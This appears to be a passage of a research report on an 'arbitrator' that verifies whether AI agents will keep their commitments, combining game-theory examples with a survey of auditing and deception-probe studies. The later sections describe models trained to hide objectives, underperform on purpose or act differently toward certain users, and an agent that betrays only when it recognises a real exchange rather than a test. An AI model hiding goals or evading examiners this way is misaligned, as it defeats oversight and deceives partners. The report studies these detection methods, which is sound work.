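The size of the effect depends on how quickly the stakes rise. Suppose an insincere agent gives up 1 unit in total by staying honest in small deals, and would gain 100 by betraying someone in a large one. Imitating a sincere agent is then worthwhile if partners trust a clean record in more than 1% of large deals. Above that rate, every insincere agent would imitate, and partners would again face a pool that is only 30% sincere, which is too risky for a large deal. In equilibrium, partners therefore trust a clean record in only about 1% of large deals, even though it has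 become better evidence of sincerity.

Reputation works better if the stakes rise slowly, because an imitator then gives up more along the way and gains less by defecting at the end. An arbitrator could help where reputation fails, since it can examine how an agent would behave in the large deal itself.

### Mediation without enforcement

Agents may also fail to agree because each knows something the other doesn't. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) compare two third parties that try to prevent a war between rivals who don't know each other's strength. The first, which they call an arbitrator but this report calls an enforcer, can impose a settlement. The second, a mediator, can only recommend one, and either side may reject it by going to war.

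In an example that fits their model, two rivals dispute something worth 1, which a war would reduce to 0.8. Each rival has a 40% chance of being strong, and only it knows whether it is. Equally matched rivals each expect 0.4 from a war. If a strong rival fights a weak one, the strong one expects 0.6 and the weak one 0.2. A strong rival that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore expects 0.52 on average from fighting, so it refuses an equal split of 0.5 each. If an equal split were the only offer, war would follow whenever at least one rival was strong, which is 64% of disputes.

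The enforcer first asks each side in private how strong it is. If both claim to be weak, it imposes an equal split. If the answers differ, it gives 0.575 to the strong side and 0.425 to the weak one. If both claim to be strong, it abandons the talks 62.5% of the time and lets them fight, and otherwise imposes an equal split. This risk of war removes the incentive to bluff, because a weak rival expects 0.47 whether it bluffs or tells the truth. Only two strong rivals go to war, and the overall risk of war is 10%.

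A mediator can't use the same terms. A strong rival offered 0.575 would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 0.6. So when the rivals differ in strength, the mediator offers the strong one 0.6 three times out of four and an equal split otherwise, which averages 0.575. A strong rival that receives an equal offer can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. With these numbers the two are equally likely, so it expects 0.5 from fighting, the same as the offer, and has no reason to refuse. The risk of war is again 10%.

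Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the best mediator prevents exactly as many wars as the best enforcer. The mediator does this by withholding information. If the rivals talked directly and told the truth, a strong one would always learn when its opponent was weak and insist on 0.6. That would make bluffing more tempting, so talks between two rivals who both claimed to be strong would have to fail more often to deter it, and the overall risk of war would be at least about 13%.

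The result requires an unbiased mediator that can commit to walking away, even when it could still broker a peace. Without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. The result also depends on what the rivals don't know about each other. Hörner and colleagues note that other researchers found no advantage for private mediation when the rivals were uncertain about each other's costs of war instead of their chances of winning. The model doesn't need anyone to enforce agreements, but war remains possible throughout, and the risk of it keeps the rivals honest.

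The model also leaves out broken agreements, the problem that Leskelä's arbitrator is meant to solve. Once both rivals accept a split, the dispute is over, and neither can take its share and attack later. The theorem therefore doesn't show that recommendations could secure the file exchange, where an agent might agree and then break its word.

This example suggests another use for an arbitrator that can examine agents. The mediator has to let some wars happen because it relies on what the rivals say about themselves. An arbitrator that could verify their strength could propose an equal split between equals and, between unequal rivals, 0.6 for the stronger and 0.4 for the weaker. Neither side could then do better by fighting, so the risk of war in this example could fall to zero. But weak rivals might prefer less verification, even though it means more war, because they would expect 0.47 with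 the mediator that hides their weakness and only 0.46 with the arbitrator.

Agents might also be able to control what they reveal without a third party. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends commitment devices to agents that can reveal private information if others behave in a certain way, and proves that these agents can reach efficient agreements under some conditions. However, it assumes that the agents are transparent to one another, while an arbitrator is meant for agents that are not.

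### Which agreements need more than a verdict

An arbitrator's verdict is enough by itself when each agent wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Suppose the two research files are halves of one design, so that sending padding to a sincere partner brings only 1.5 instead of 3, while the other payoffs stay the same. Working together brings 2, so neither agent is tempted to betray a partner it trusts. A will cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will, and an accurate report can give it that confidence. Many failures of trust may be of this kind, where agents defect because they fear each other rather than because they would gain from betrayal.

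In the original file exchange, an agent does gain by betraying a sincere partner. A verdict beforehand can still support cooperation, but only between agents that have bound themselves or that care about keeping their word. For agents that decide by payoff at the last moment, the exchange has to be part of a longer relationship. If A and B traded files every month and a betrayal ended the trade for good, a defector would gain 1 extra unit now and lose 1 unit in every later month. Cooperation could then last if each agent valued next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's and could soon tell real results from padding.

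Neither approach works for a deal in which one betrayal could destroy the victim, if the agents are free to choose and care only about the payoff. The betrayer would have no later trade to lose, and an accurate arbitrator would reject such agents. The deal needs someone who can enforce it or control the agents' actions, unless the parties can break it into steps small enough that no single betrayal is worth losing the rest of the deal.

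## Why would agents with different preferences accept verification?

An enforcer could secure the deals that an arbitrator can't secure with a verdict, but the agents would first have to agree on its laws and penalties. Suppose A thinks agents should be free to copy themselves and B wants a ban on copying. An enforcer with general powers has to side with one of them. It also needs penalties that deter agents with very different goals, and a fine would do little to deter an agent that has no use for money. An arbitrator avoids both problems. A and B can leave copying out of their contract, exchange their files and keep disagreeing about everything else.

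Leskelä thinks this could make an overseer that only verifies more acceptable, even to agents with unusual views about what a society's rules should be. To have reason to accept the arbitrator, an agent only has to believe that being able to make voluntary credible commitments will benefit it on average over the situations it may face, even if it loses in some of them.

The option of verification may leave an agent worse off, even though every deal is voluntary. The agent can decline any contract it dislikes, but other agents can use verification to make new commitments that may be bad for it. Partners may also draw conclusions from its refusal to be examined.

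### Defectors and fees

Even agents that plan to defect may welcome an arbitrator if it makes enough mistakes. Suppose that in the earlier file exchange, 30% of agents are sincere, and the arbitrator passes 90% of sincere agents and 20% of insincere ones. Two agents meet at random and trade only if both pass. For any agent, the chance that its partner is sincere and passes is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that its partner is insincere and passes is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

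A sincere agent still gains or loses 1 unit per deal, so its expected gain per encounter is

0.9 × (0.27 − 0.14) = 0.117.

An insincere agent gains twice as much from a sincere partner but passes less often:

0.2 × (0.27 × 2) = 0.108.

Sincere agents in a population like this would refuse to trade without an arbitrator, and no one would gain anything. So insincere agents have almost as much reason to want the arbitrator as sincere agents do.

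Agents' interests change if most of them are honest. With 80% sincere, agents would trade without any examination, and an insincere agent would gain 1.6 per encounter. If every deal had to go through the arbitrator, it would gain only about 0.29, while a sincere agent's gain would rise from 0.60 to 0.61. Insincere agents would therefore strongly oppose the arbitrator, and sincere agents would be nearly indifferent to it.

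A fee might keep insincere agents away. In the 30% population, it would have to be more than 0.108 per examination to deter them and less than 0.117 to keep the sincere agents, which is a very small target. The target grows quickly as the false acceptance rate falls:

| False acceptance rate | Fee needed to deter insincere agents | Most that sincere agents would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.108 | 0.117 |
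| 10% | 0.054 | 0.180 |
| 5% | 0.027 | 0.212 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.237 |

Above a false acceptance rate of about 21%, the order reverses, and a rising fee drives out the sincere agents first.

Whether a fee separates sincere from insincere agents also depends on who they expect to apply. If only sincere agents applied, each would gain 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.243 even with the 20% false acceptance rate, because there would be no defectors to accept. An insincere agent that joined them would gain only 0.108. A fee of 0.2 would therefore separate the two groups if everyone expected it to. If agents instead expected a mixed pool, none would pay 0.2 to apply.

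The arbitrator should charge for the examination. If it charged only the agents it accepted, a sincere agent would pay up to 0.117 / 0.9 = 0.13 and an insincere one up to 0.108 / 0.2 = 0.54, so a fee between those amounts would drive away only the sincere agents. A deposit that agents lose if they fail would work much better. With a deposit of 0.5, a sincere agent would lose 0.05 on average and still come out ahead, while an insincere agent would expect to lose 0.4 and so stay away. Losing the deposit is close to a punishment, though for failing an examination rather than breaking a contract. Some honest agents would also lose their deposits, and an arbitrator that kept the money would have a reason to reject agents.

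### Losing from other agents' commitments

Honest agents can lose as well, because a partner that becomes credible may use its credibility to get better terms. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

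Suppose A chooses up or down while B chooses left or right. B does better by playing left whatever A does, so A expects left, plays down and gets 2, while B gets 1. Now suppose A can simulate B for free. If B commits to right and A learns this by simulating B, A's best reply is up, which gives B 2 and A only 1. Free simulation therefore creates a second equilibrium in which A is worse off, even though A didn't have to simulate B. An arbitrator that vouched for B's plan to play right could harm A in the same way.

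B can also choose which of its plans to reveal. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a game in which A moves first and judges each move by the worst result it considers possible. A would normally go right, which gives B a payoff of 2. B truthfully commits to a particular reply if A goes left, so A goes left and B gets 3. A perfectly accurate arbitrator would confirm B's statement, even though B chose to reveal that plan because it would move A in the direction B wants.

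Some cooperation depends on secrets. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one founder invites another to join a business that would earn each of them 100. The second founder would lock the profits behind a four-letter password, and the first wouldn't risk guessing it, because a wrong guess means prison. If the first founder could easily simulate the second, it would learn the password and take the money. The second founder foresees this and turns the project down, so neither earns the 100. An arbitrator that answered only the question in the contract would not cause this particular loss, because its answer wouldn't include the password.

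Deals can also harm agents outside them. Suppose there are ten agents, and each deal gives its two parties 1 unit each but takes 0.2 units from each of the other eight, perhaps because they compete with the parties. The deal creates 2 units and destroys 1.6, so if every agent is a party equally often, everyone gains on average. If each outsider loses 0.3 units instead, the deal destroys 2.4 and everyone loses on average. Any two agents would still want their own deal, so all ten would keep using an arbitrator that made them all worse off. They should prefer a world without one. Being free to decline contracts doesn't help them, because the harm comes from contracts they aren't party to.

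Leskelä's claim is best supported when distrust is the only obstacle. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games, if simulation takes few enough resources, it always adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to anything they could reach without it. This is not guaranteed in other games, and they show that in general it is computationally hard even to determine whether simulation would help. An agent may also expect mostly to be an outsider, or mostly to face partners that would exploit their new credibility. An average benefit across all agents gives such an agent no reason to agree.

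### When a refusal becomes bad news

An agent that would prefer no arbitrator may still ask for an examination, through a process economists call unravelling. Unravelling concerns private information that its holder can prove or withhold but can't fake. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the result to work that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981.

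Suppose five agents keep their promises 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. Partners know these figures but not which agent is which, so they treat each agent as 50% reliable. If an accurate examination is free, the 90% agent takes it. The average among the other four falls to 40%, so the 70% and 50% agents also gain by taking it. The remaining two average 20%, so the 30% agent takes it too. Only the 10% agent refuses, and partners can infer its reliability from that refusal.

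No agent was forced to apply, but the arbitrator's arrival left the agent that is only 30% reliable worse off, because partners used to treat it as 50% reliable. Staying out would not have protected it, so its application is poor evidence that the arbitrator benefits it. Leskelä's argument requires agents to gain from the whole arrangement, and wide participation could occur without that gain.

Unravelling can also stop early. DiGiovanni and Clifton list several reasons from the literature, and most of them would apply to an arbitrator.

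Cost is one reason an agent might decline verification. Suppose each percentage point of trust is worth 0.01 units to an agent, and an examination costs 0.25 units. The agents that are 90% and 70% reliable still pay for it. The other three average 30%, so the 50% agent would gain only 0.2 units by proving its reliability, and it declines the examination. Partners then can't tell this fairly reliable agent from a very unreliable one.

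Partners may also be unsure whether an agent could have taken the examination. The arbitrator might be unable to read the agent's design, or its owner might forbid access. In the population with 30% sincere agents, suppose that half of all agents have an innocent reason of this kind and that the arbitrator is perfect. Out of 100 agents, 15 sincere ones and all 70 insincere ones go unexamined. A partner that meets an unexamined agent should therefore lower its estimate that the agent is sincere from 30% to about 18%, which hurts the agent but falls far short of exposing it as insincere.

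Mistakes by the arbitrator can also give insincere agents a reason to apply. An insincere agent gains nothing from an examination that is certain to expose it. If it has a 20% chance of passing and the examination is free, however, it applies like everyone else. Partners would still find a refusal suspicious, but they can no longer learn anything from an agent's willingness to be examined and must rely on the verdict alone.

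Finally, even an honest agent may have information that would harm it if revealed. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings in which a principal who knew everything about an agent would set terms that the agent was barely willing to accept. The agent therefore prefers to keep some information from the principal. In some equilibria, being able to show hard evidence leaves the agent worse off than having none. An AI agent that would settle for 5% of the gains from a deal has good reason to fear an examination that reveals this, but less reason to fear a report that covers only whether it will keep its word.

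### Disclosure with conditions attached

In the published version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton ask what agents could achieve if they disclosed private information only to partners that had committed not to misuse it. In their main example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point, and country 1 could then make a sneak attack there. Without inspections, such an attack is too risky because country 1 would have to guess between the two places.

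The paper leaves the values open, so this example uses one set that fits. The territory is worth 1, and a war costs each side 0.1. A strong country 2 wins 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, so their expected payoffs from war are 0.7 and 0.3. Country 1 believes there is a 10% chance that country 2 is strong. Its best offer is 0.3, which a weak country 2 accepts, but a strong one goes to war.

If a strong country 2 invited the inspectors, country 1 would at best raise its offer to 0.7, which is no more than country 2 expects from a war. Country 1 would also know where to attack. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights, and country 1 gets 0.1 from the war. Both would have preferred a split of 0.75 for country 2 and 0.25 for country 1.

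The proposed remedy gives each side a commitment device that fixes in advance what its owner will do and disclose, depending on the other side's device. Country 2's device discloses the country's strength and weak point only if country 1's device is bound to offer the right split and leave the weak point alone. Country 1's device makes the better offer only if country 2's device discloses that country 2 is strong. If each device meets the other's conditions, the inspectors' findings are disclosed and there is no war.

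With more than two players, if one submits a different device, the others share their private information among themselves but withhold it from that player. They then act to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Withholding the information is part of the punishment, because a player that had it could often defend itself better.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such devices can reach any feasible outcome in which each player, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it in this way. These outcomes include efficient ones, where no player could do better without another doing worse.

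Earlier work by Forges gave players commitment devices without verifiable disclosure, so an agreement also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie. This requirement often rules out efficient agreements. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation can't always complete every trade that would benefit both. If players can verify what others disclose, nobody can lie, so agreements don't have to remove the incentive to do so.

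The devices need no trusted third party, which DiGiovanni and Clifton regard as an advantage, but they require a great deal of transparency. The basic devices are as brittle as Tennenholtz's program, since each cooperates only with the exact devices it expects. A more flexible version adapts Oesterheld's programs, including their small probability of cooperating unconditionally. If that probability is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by cheating. But each player has to show that the program it shared controls its behaviour, and the program's code may reveal information the player wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present institution or AI system has the abilities their framework assumes.

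An arbitrator could examine country 2 and tell country 1 that the army is strong without revealing the weak point, so country 1 would gain no new opportunity to attack. Country 1 would still have to keep its promise about the split, and the arbitrator could check whether it would do so before country 2 agreed to anything. This arrangement is less demanding than mutual transparency, but country 2 would have to trust the arbitrator with its secret.

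### Why some defectors survive

Examinations take resources, and agents that rarely meet a defector will be tempted to skip them. The economist Robert Frank based his theory of honesty partly on this. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models how people might come to have tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive. A blush can expose a lie, but someone known to blush when lying has an advantage wherever a deal requires trust.

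Honest people do well together, but cheats still exist because investigating everybody takes too much effort. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Defectors could then deal only with one another, and they would die out. Without such a mark, cooperators sometimes deal with defectors by mistake. The more effort detection takes, the larger the share of defectors the population can support.

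For example, suppose that in the file exchange, a perfect examination of one partner reduces an agent's gain by 0.1 units, and let h be the share of agents that are sincere. A sincere agent that checks every partner trades only with sincere ones and gains h − 0.1 on average. A sincere agent that trusts everyone gains h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 on average. The two strategies yield the same gain when h is 90%.

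Now suppose that whichever type of agent earns more becomes more common. When more than 90% of agents are sincere, checking isn't worth its cost, so sincere agents stop checking and insincere agents earn more than sincere ones. When fewer than 90% are sincere, sincere agents check everybody and insincere agents earn nothing. The population therefore settles at 90% sincere. If an examination costs 0.3, the population settles at 70% sincere.

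There is also a lower threshold. If fewer than 10% of agents are sincere at the start, the 0.1 in payoff that an agent gives up for an examination is more than it can expect to gain from it. Sincere agents then neither check nor trade, so honesty has no advantage that could help it spread.

Compulsory examination would improve on the 90% outcome. Insincere agents would earn nothing and disappear, and each sincere agent would gain 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per deal instead of 0.8. But with no defectors left, any two agents could each save 0.1 by quietly skipping the check, so someone would have to enforce it.

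The main example from Kovařík and colleagues is an earlier version of the game with Alice and Bob's robot, and it has the same structure. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out whether it will cooperate.

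In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble instructs the assistant to defect 7% of the time. Alice simulates the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Her expected gain is $16,250 either way, since a simulation costs her $7,000 and blind trust carries a 7% chance of losing $100,000. Bobble's expected gain is $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects in the hope that Alice won't check. Both do much better than if Alice walked away.

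If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble's defection rate, however, would fall to 1%. Cheaper verification thus improves behaviour without making agents verify more often, so a researcher who measured its success by usage would miss the effect.

Low prices don't guarantee cooperation, however. In another equilibrium, Bobble defects so often that Alice walks away without paying for a simulation. If she is certain that Bobble will defect, even a free simulation has no value to her, because it can only confirm what she already believes. A cheap, accurate arbitrator could therefore have no customers, and someone might have to subsidise the first examinations. If the subsidy is large enough that Alice gets paid to simulate, she always does, and the equilibrium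 without trust disappears.

In both examples, the remaining share of defectors equals the cost of checking divided by the loss from a betrayal. With a $7,000 check and a $100,000 loss, that is 7%. For the deals in which a betrayal causes a loss of 99 units, an examination at 0.1 units would leave only about one defector in a thousand. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* attributes a similar idea to Frank's later work, that investment in scrutiny grows with the harm that cheats can do. It adds that the abilities to read and to manipulate others may evolve together, and that either may outpace the other. The calculations above assume a perfect examination at a fixed price, so they leave this out. For an arbitrator of highly capable agents, the price would probably depend on how much the agents spend on fooling it.

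### Who pays for it

The fee calculation illustrates Leskelä's worry about the cost of an arbitrator. A deal that is certain to succeed is worth 1 unit to a sincere agent, but an examination by the arbitrator with a 20% false acceptance rate is worth only 0.117, because most encounters end without a trade and some end in betrayal. If each examination costs 0.1 to run, agents will pay for it in deals of this size but not in deals 20% smaller, where it is worth about 0.094.

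Her reply, that agents may need the arbitrator only for a time, addresses running costs better than the cost of building the system, because a short period of use leaves fewer examinations from which to recover that cost. At a running cost of 0.1, the arbitrator could collect at most 0.017 more than it spends on each sincere agent, so recovering a building cost of, say, 1,000 units would take about 59,000 such examinations. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, it would take about 7,300, though a system that accurate would presumably cost more. Using one examination for many deals would lower the cost per deal, but partners would then be relying on an older verdict about an agent that may have changed.

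Somebody also has to pay for the system before the first examination. Leskelä suggests that people in AI laboratories or safety organisations might set it up, AI systems might build it jointly, or one well-placed agent might build it to gain security and resources. If AI systems built it jointly, each would have to trust the others to contribute, because no arbitrator would yet exist to verify their promises. They could pay in small instalments and stop if anyone fell behind. A single founder wouldn't depend on others to contribute, but its customers would have to trust it.

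Leskelä also sketches a cheaper alternative that needs no central system. If A and B can read each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of a common history, A and C can reach an agreement through B, which might charge for the service. Larger networks could link agents that have no direct reason to trust one another, although the risk of failure grows with each link. If each link is 95% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of two links will hold about 90% of the time and a chain of five about 77%. Such links exist only where agents happen to have similar designs or shared histories, and Leskelä herself considers the step from this sketch to a practical system shaky.

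## What information would the arbitrator need?

To tell A whether B will send its real results on Friday, the arbitrator needs evidence about B, and B or its owner controls most of that evidence. The table lists what the arbitrator might ask for, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Evidence | What B gives up |
|---|---|
| The contract and B's incentives | The terms of the deal and what B stands to gain |
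| B's record of conduct | Logs of earlier deals, or the names of earlier partners |
| B's answers and its behaviour in tests | A channel for questions, or a copy to run (*black-box access*, meaning inputs and outputs only) |
| B's weights and activations | The model itself (*white-box access*, which includes the numbers the model computes as it works) |
| B's training data and history | The data, methods and earlier versions that produced B |
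| B's surroundings | A list of its tools, memory, copies and running programs, and of its powers to change itself |

Leskelä expects that judgments of honesty would rest partly on an agent's origins and history, slight inconsistencies in its behaviour, and other outward signs that it failed to hide. A reader of her post was more hopeful about examining the network itself, suggesting that scrutinising a large neural network may be easier than hiding intentions in one, and that the arbitrator might need to know little about how people trained it. Giving the arbitrator access to the network would raise problems of secrecy between rivals. Part of the disagreement is about whether any system could understand an agent as complex as B, and experiments on current models are relevant to the rest.

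### The contract and the agent's incentives

The arbitrator needs the contract and its payoffs to see when an agent would gain by breaking its promise. In the file exchange, padding gives B 1 extra unit, so the arbitrator has to find some reason why B would forgo it. It has less to check when the two files are halves of one design and betrayal brings no gain.

The kind of promise also matters. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. The models broke promises of support and promises to attack 60% to 78% of the time, but kept promises of defence or neutrality more often. They apparently promised what they could easily keep and broke the promises that would have restricted them most. They also more often betrayed their immediate neighbours, who were natural early allies and eventual competitors.

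Figures like these would give the arbitrator a starting estimate before it had looked at B. But the estimate is the same for every agent that signs the same contract, so it can't distinguish a sincere B from an insincere one. It also leaves out whatever B values besides the payoffs in the contract.

The wording of a promise also does not show that both sides take it as one. Shi and colleagues mixed models from different developers in their repeated games and found that some models treated a public announcement as binding while others treated it as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The arbitrator should therefore establish that B understands its statement as a commitment before asking whether B will keep it.

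### The record of conduct

A record of agent B's earlier deals shows how B acted when a promise came due, which an interview cannot show. The record is most useful when those deals resembled the present one and B has not changed since. Neither condition is easy to meet, even over a few rounds of a simple game.

In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games Shi and colleagues used, a group splits a restaurant bill, so each player is tempted to order the expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% in later rounds. An arbitrator with data from only the first round would have permanently rejected the model.

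Counting breaches can also mislead. In the same game, Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. All five players did better than they would have by ordering the expensive meal. Ranking agents by broken promises would place Llama among the worst partners in the study, although its breaches did its partners little harm.

The arbitrator would also need to know what each agent promised, because an agent's level of cooperation doesn't show whether it is honest. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), language models decided how many tokens to contribute to a group. With no manager and no communication, Grok cooperated in only 16% of cases and Qwen never did. Yet Grok's deception rate was only 0.9%, while Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. An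 arbitrator that looked only at contributions would have seen two similar defectors.

### Answers and behaviour in tests

An arbitrator could also question B or put it in invented situations. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained to pursue and conceal a hidden objective, reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading. Human teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of the four found it (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). In a later auditing game, black-box access was not enough for the teams to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

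Teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to audit. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests. The researchers instilled the behaviour with either documents that described it or sample conversations that displayed it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

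The investigator chatted with a model, sometimes using an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

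Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the investigator averaged 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

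The contract gives the arbitrator a hypothesis to check, that B will send padding. This would make its task easier in one respect, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis against evidence was easy compared with thinking of the right one. Their investigator sometimes had strong clues and still guessed wrong. But the arbitrator has to return one verdict rather than ten guesses.

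Behaviour that depends on a hidden condition is harder to find. One group of models gave only positive feedback to users who seemed to be researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, because the investigator had no reason to pose as one of those researchers. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users from Anthropic, which led the investigator to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

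### Tests that the agent recognises

The hidden condition that changes B's behavior might be that the deal is real. If B can tell a test from a real exchange, its good conduct in the test doesn't show that it would behave well in the exchange. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this awareness among the problems that researchers would have to overcome to make any strong claim about a model's beliefs.

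Tests that B can't tell apart from real exchanges would deter betrayal as well as detect it. Suppose the arbitrator runs copies of B through 300 such tests for every real exchange. Whenever B faces an exchange, the chance that it is real is 1 in 301. Padding in a real exchange gains B 1 unit. Padding in a test gets B rejected, which loses it the 1 unit it would have gained from an honest deal. Padding is therefore worthwhile only if the exchange is more than 50% likely to be real, so even a selfish B would send real results every time.

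Now suppose that every real exchange has some feature, perhaps a live connection to A's server, that appears by accident in only 1 test in 1,000. The 300 tests contain 0.3 such cases on average, so an exchange with the feature is about 77% likely to be real. If B pads whenever it sees the feature and cooperates otherwise, it has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests and then betraying A.

More than 1,000 tests would make that strategy unprofitable, because tests with the feature would then outnumber real exchanges. If betrayal gained B 99 units instead of 1, the arbitrator would need more than 99,000 tests. The arbitrator could instead remove the feature, but it would first have to notice the feature, and a capable agent may notice features that the arbitrator has missed.

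### Weights and activations

White-box access could provide evidence that does not depend on B's cooperation, but it added little in *AuditBench*. On the easiest group of models, tools that used activations raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On both groups with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. The best black-box tools did better than the tools that used activations, even on the easiest group.

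One of the white-box tools was an activation oracle, a model that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. It helped a lot in some cases. For example, the investigator found one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with the oracle. But two black-box tools reached 15 of 16. The oracle's descriptions also came from 50 generic prompts, and the investigator still had to work out what they meant.

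Most other research uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise some property of a model, such as lying, from its activations. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a method based on answer probabilities on 31 open-weight models instructed to lie. Typical balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85. This measure averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then trained models to hold a secret and deny it, with no instruction to lie in the prompt. On these models the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

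A separate model that read the liars' written reasoning scored 0.82. This score overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret. They conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". For many deals, an arbitrator would need at least that much confidence in its verdict.

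Newer probes do much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. They questioned eight models that each had a hidden goal, seven of them from the earlier study. Each model falsely denied its own goal and truthfully denied goals it didn't have. After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how the probe's score differed between a "yes" and a "no". On five of the eight models, the probe ranked a lie above an honest denial more than 90% of the time.

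The model's answer probabilities worked about as well as the probe. The researchers compared each model's probabilities of answering "no" and "yes" to the follow-up question, and the median result across the eight models was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. For this task, an arbitrator that could see B's answer probabilities might not need B's activations.

The eighth model shows a more serious limit. It promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. When the model talked to business customers, the probe caught 94% of its lies and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest answers. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not believe it has the goal. If B adopts one persona with an examiner and another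 with a trading partner, the arbitrator might examine the wrong one.

The probes also detect statements that a model believes to be false, not its intentions. There is no lie to detect if B says it will send real results and has not yet decided otherwise, or if B thinks betrayal is right and never pretends otherwise to itself. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes caught a hostile model that lied but missed an equally hostile one that rationalised its behaviour.

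Published accuracy figures can also be unreliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, built probes that were nearly perfect on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored most of the accuracy, even on styles absent from the training data. Changes in the kind of deception may be harder to handle. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that standard probes did poorly across varied collections of deceptive text and attributes this to how much the kinds of deception differ. Cooney and colleagues re-ran an influential study that had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected an error in how its code set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

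### Being told to betray and deciding to

A probe can score well without detecting what its users care about. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) studied groups of three to eight agents that discussed a case in four public rounds and then voted. In some groups, certain members had a secret instruction to push for an option that the evidence did not support. In earlier tests, probes had separated such colluders from honest agents almost perfectly. But only the colluders in those tests had been instructed to collude, so the probes could have been detecting the instruction rather than the collusion.

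Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. One published probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. When the researchers trained a new probe on refusers as well, it separated the two groups perfectly, but mainly by detecting the text that told refusers they had declined. With the instructions removed, it ranked a colluder above a refuser 61% of the time.

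An arbitrator's builders could easily make the same mistake. They need examples of insincere agents, and the simplest way to get them is to instruct some agents to break their promises. A probe trained on those examples might learn to detect the instruction rather than the insincerity. B would then pass, because it decided to send padding without being instructed to.

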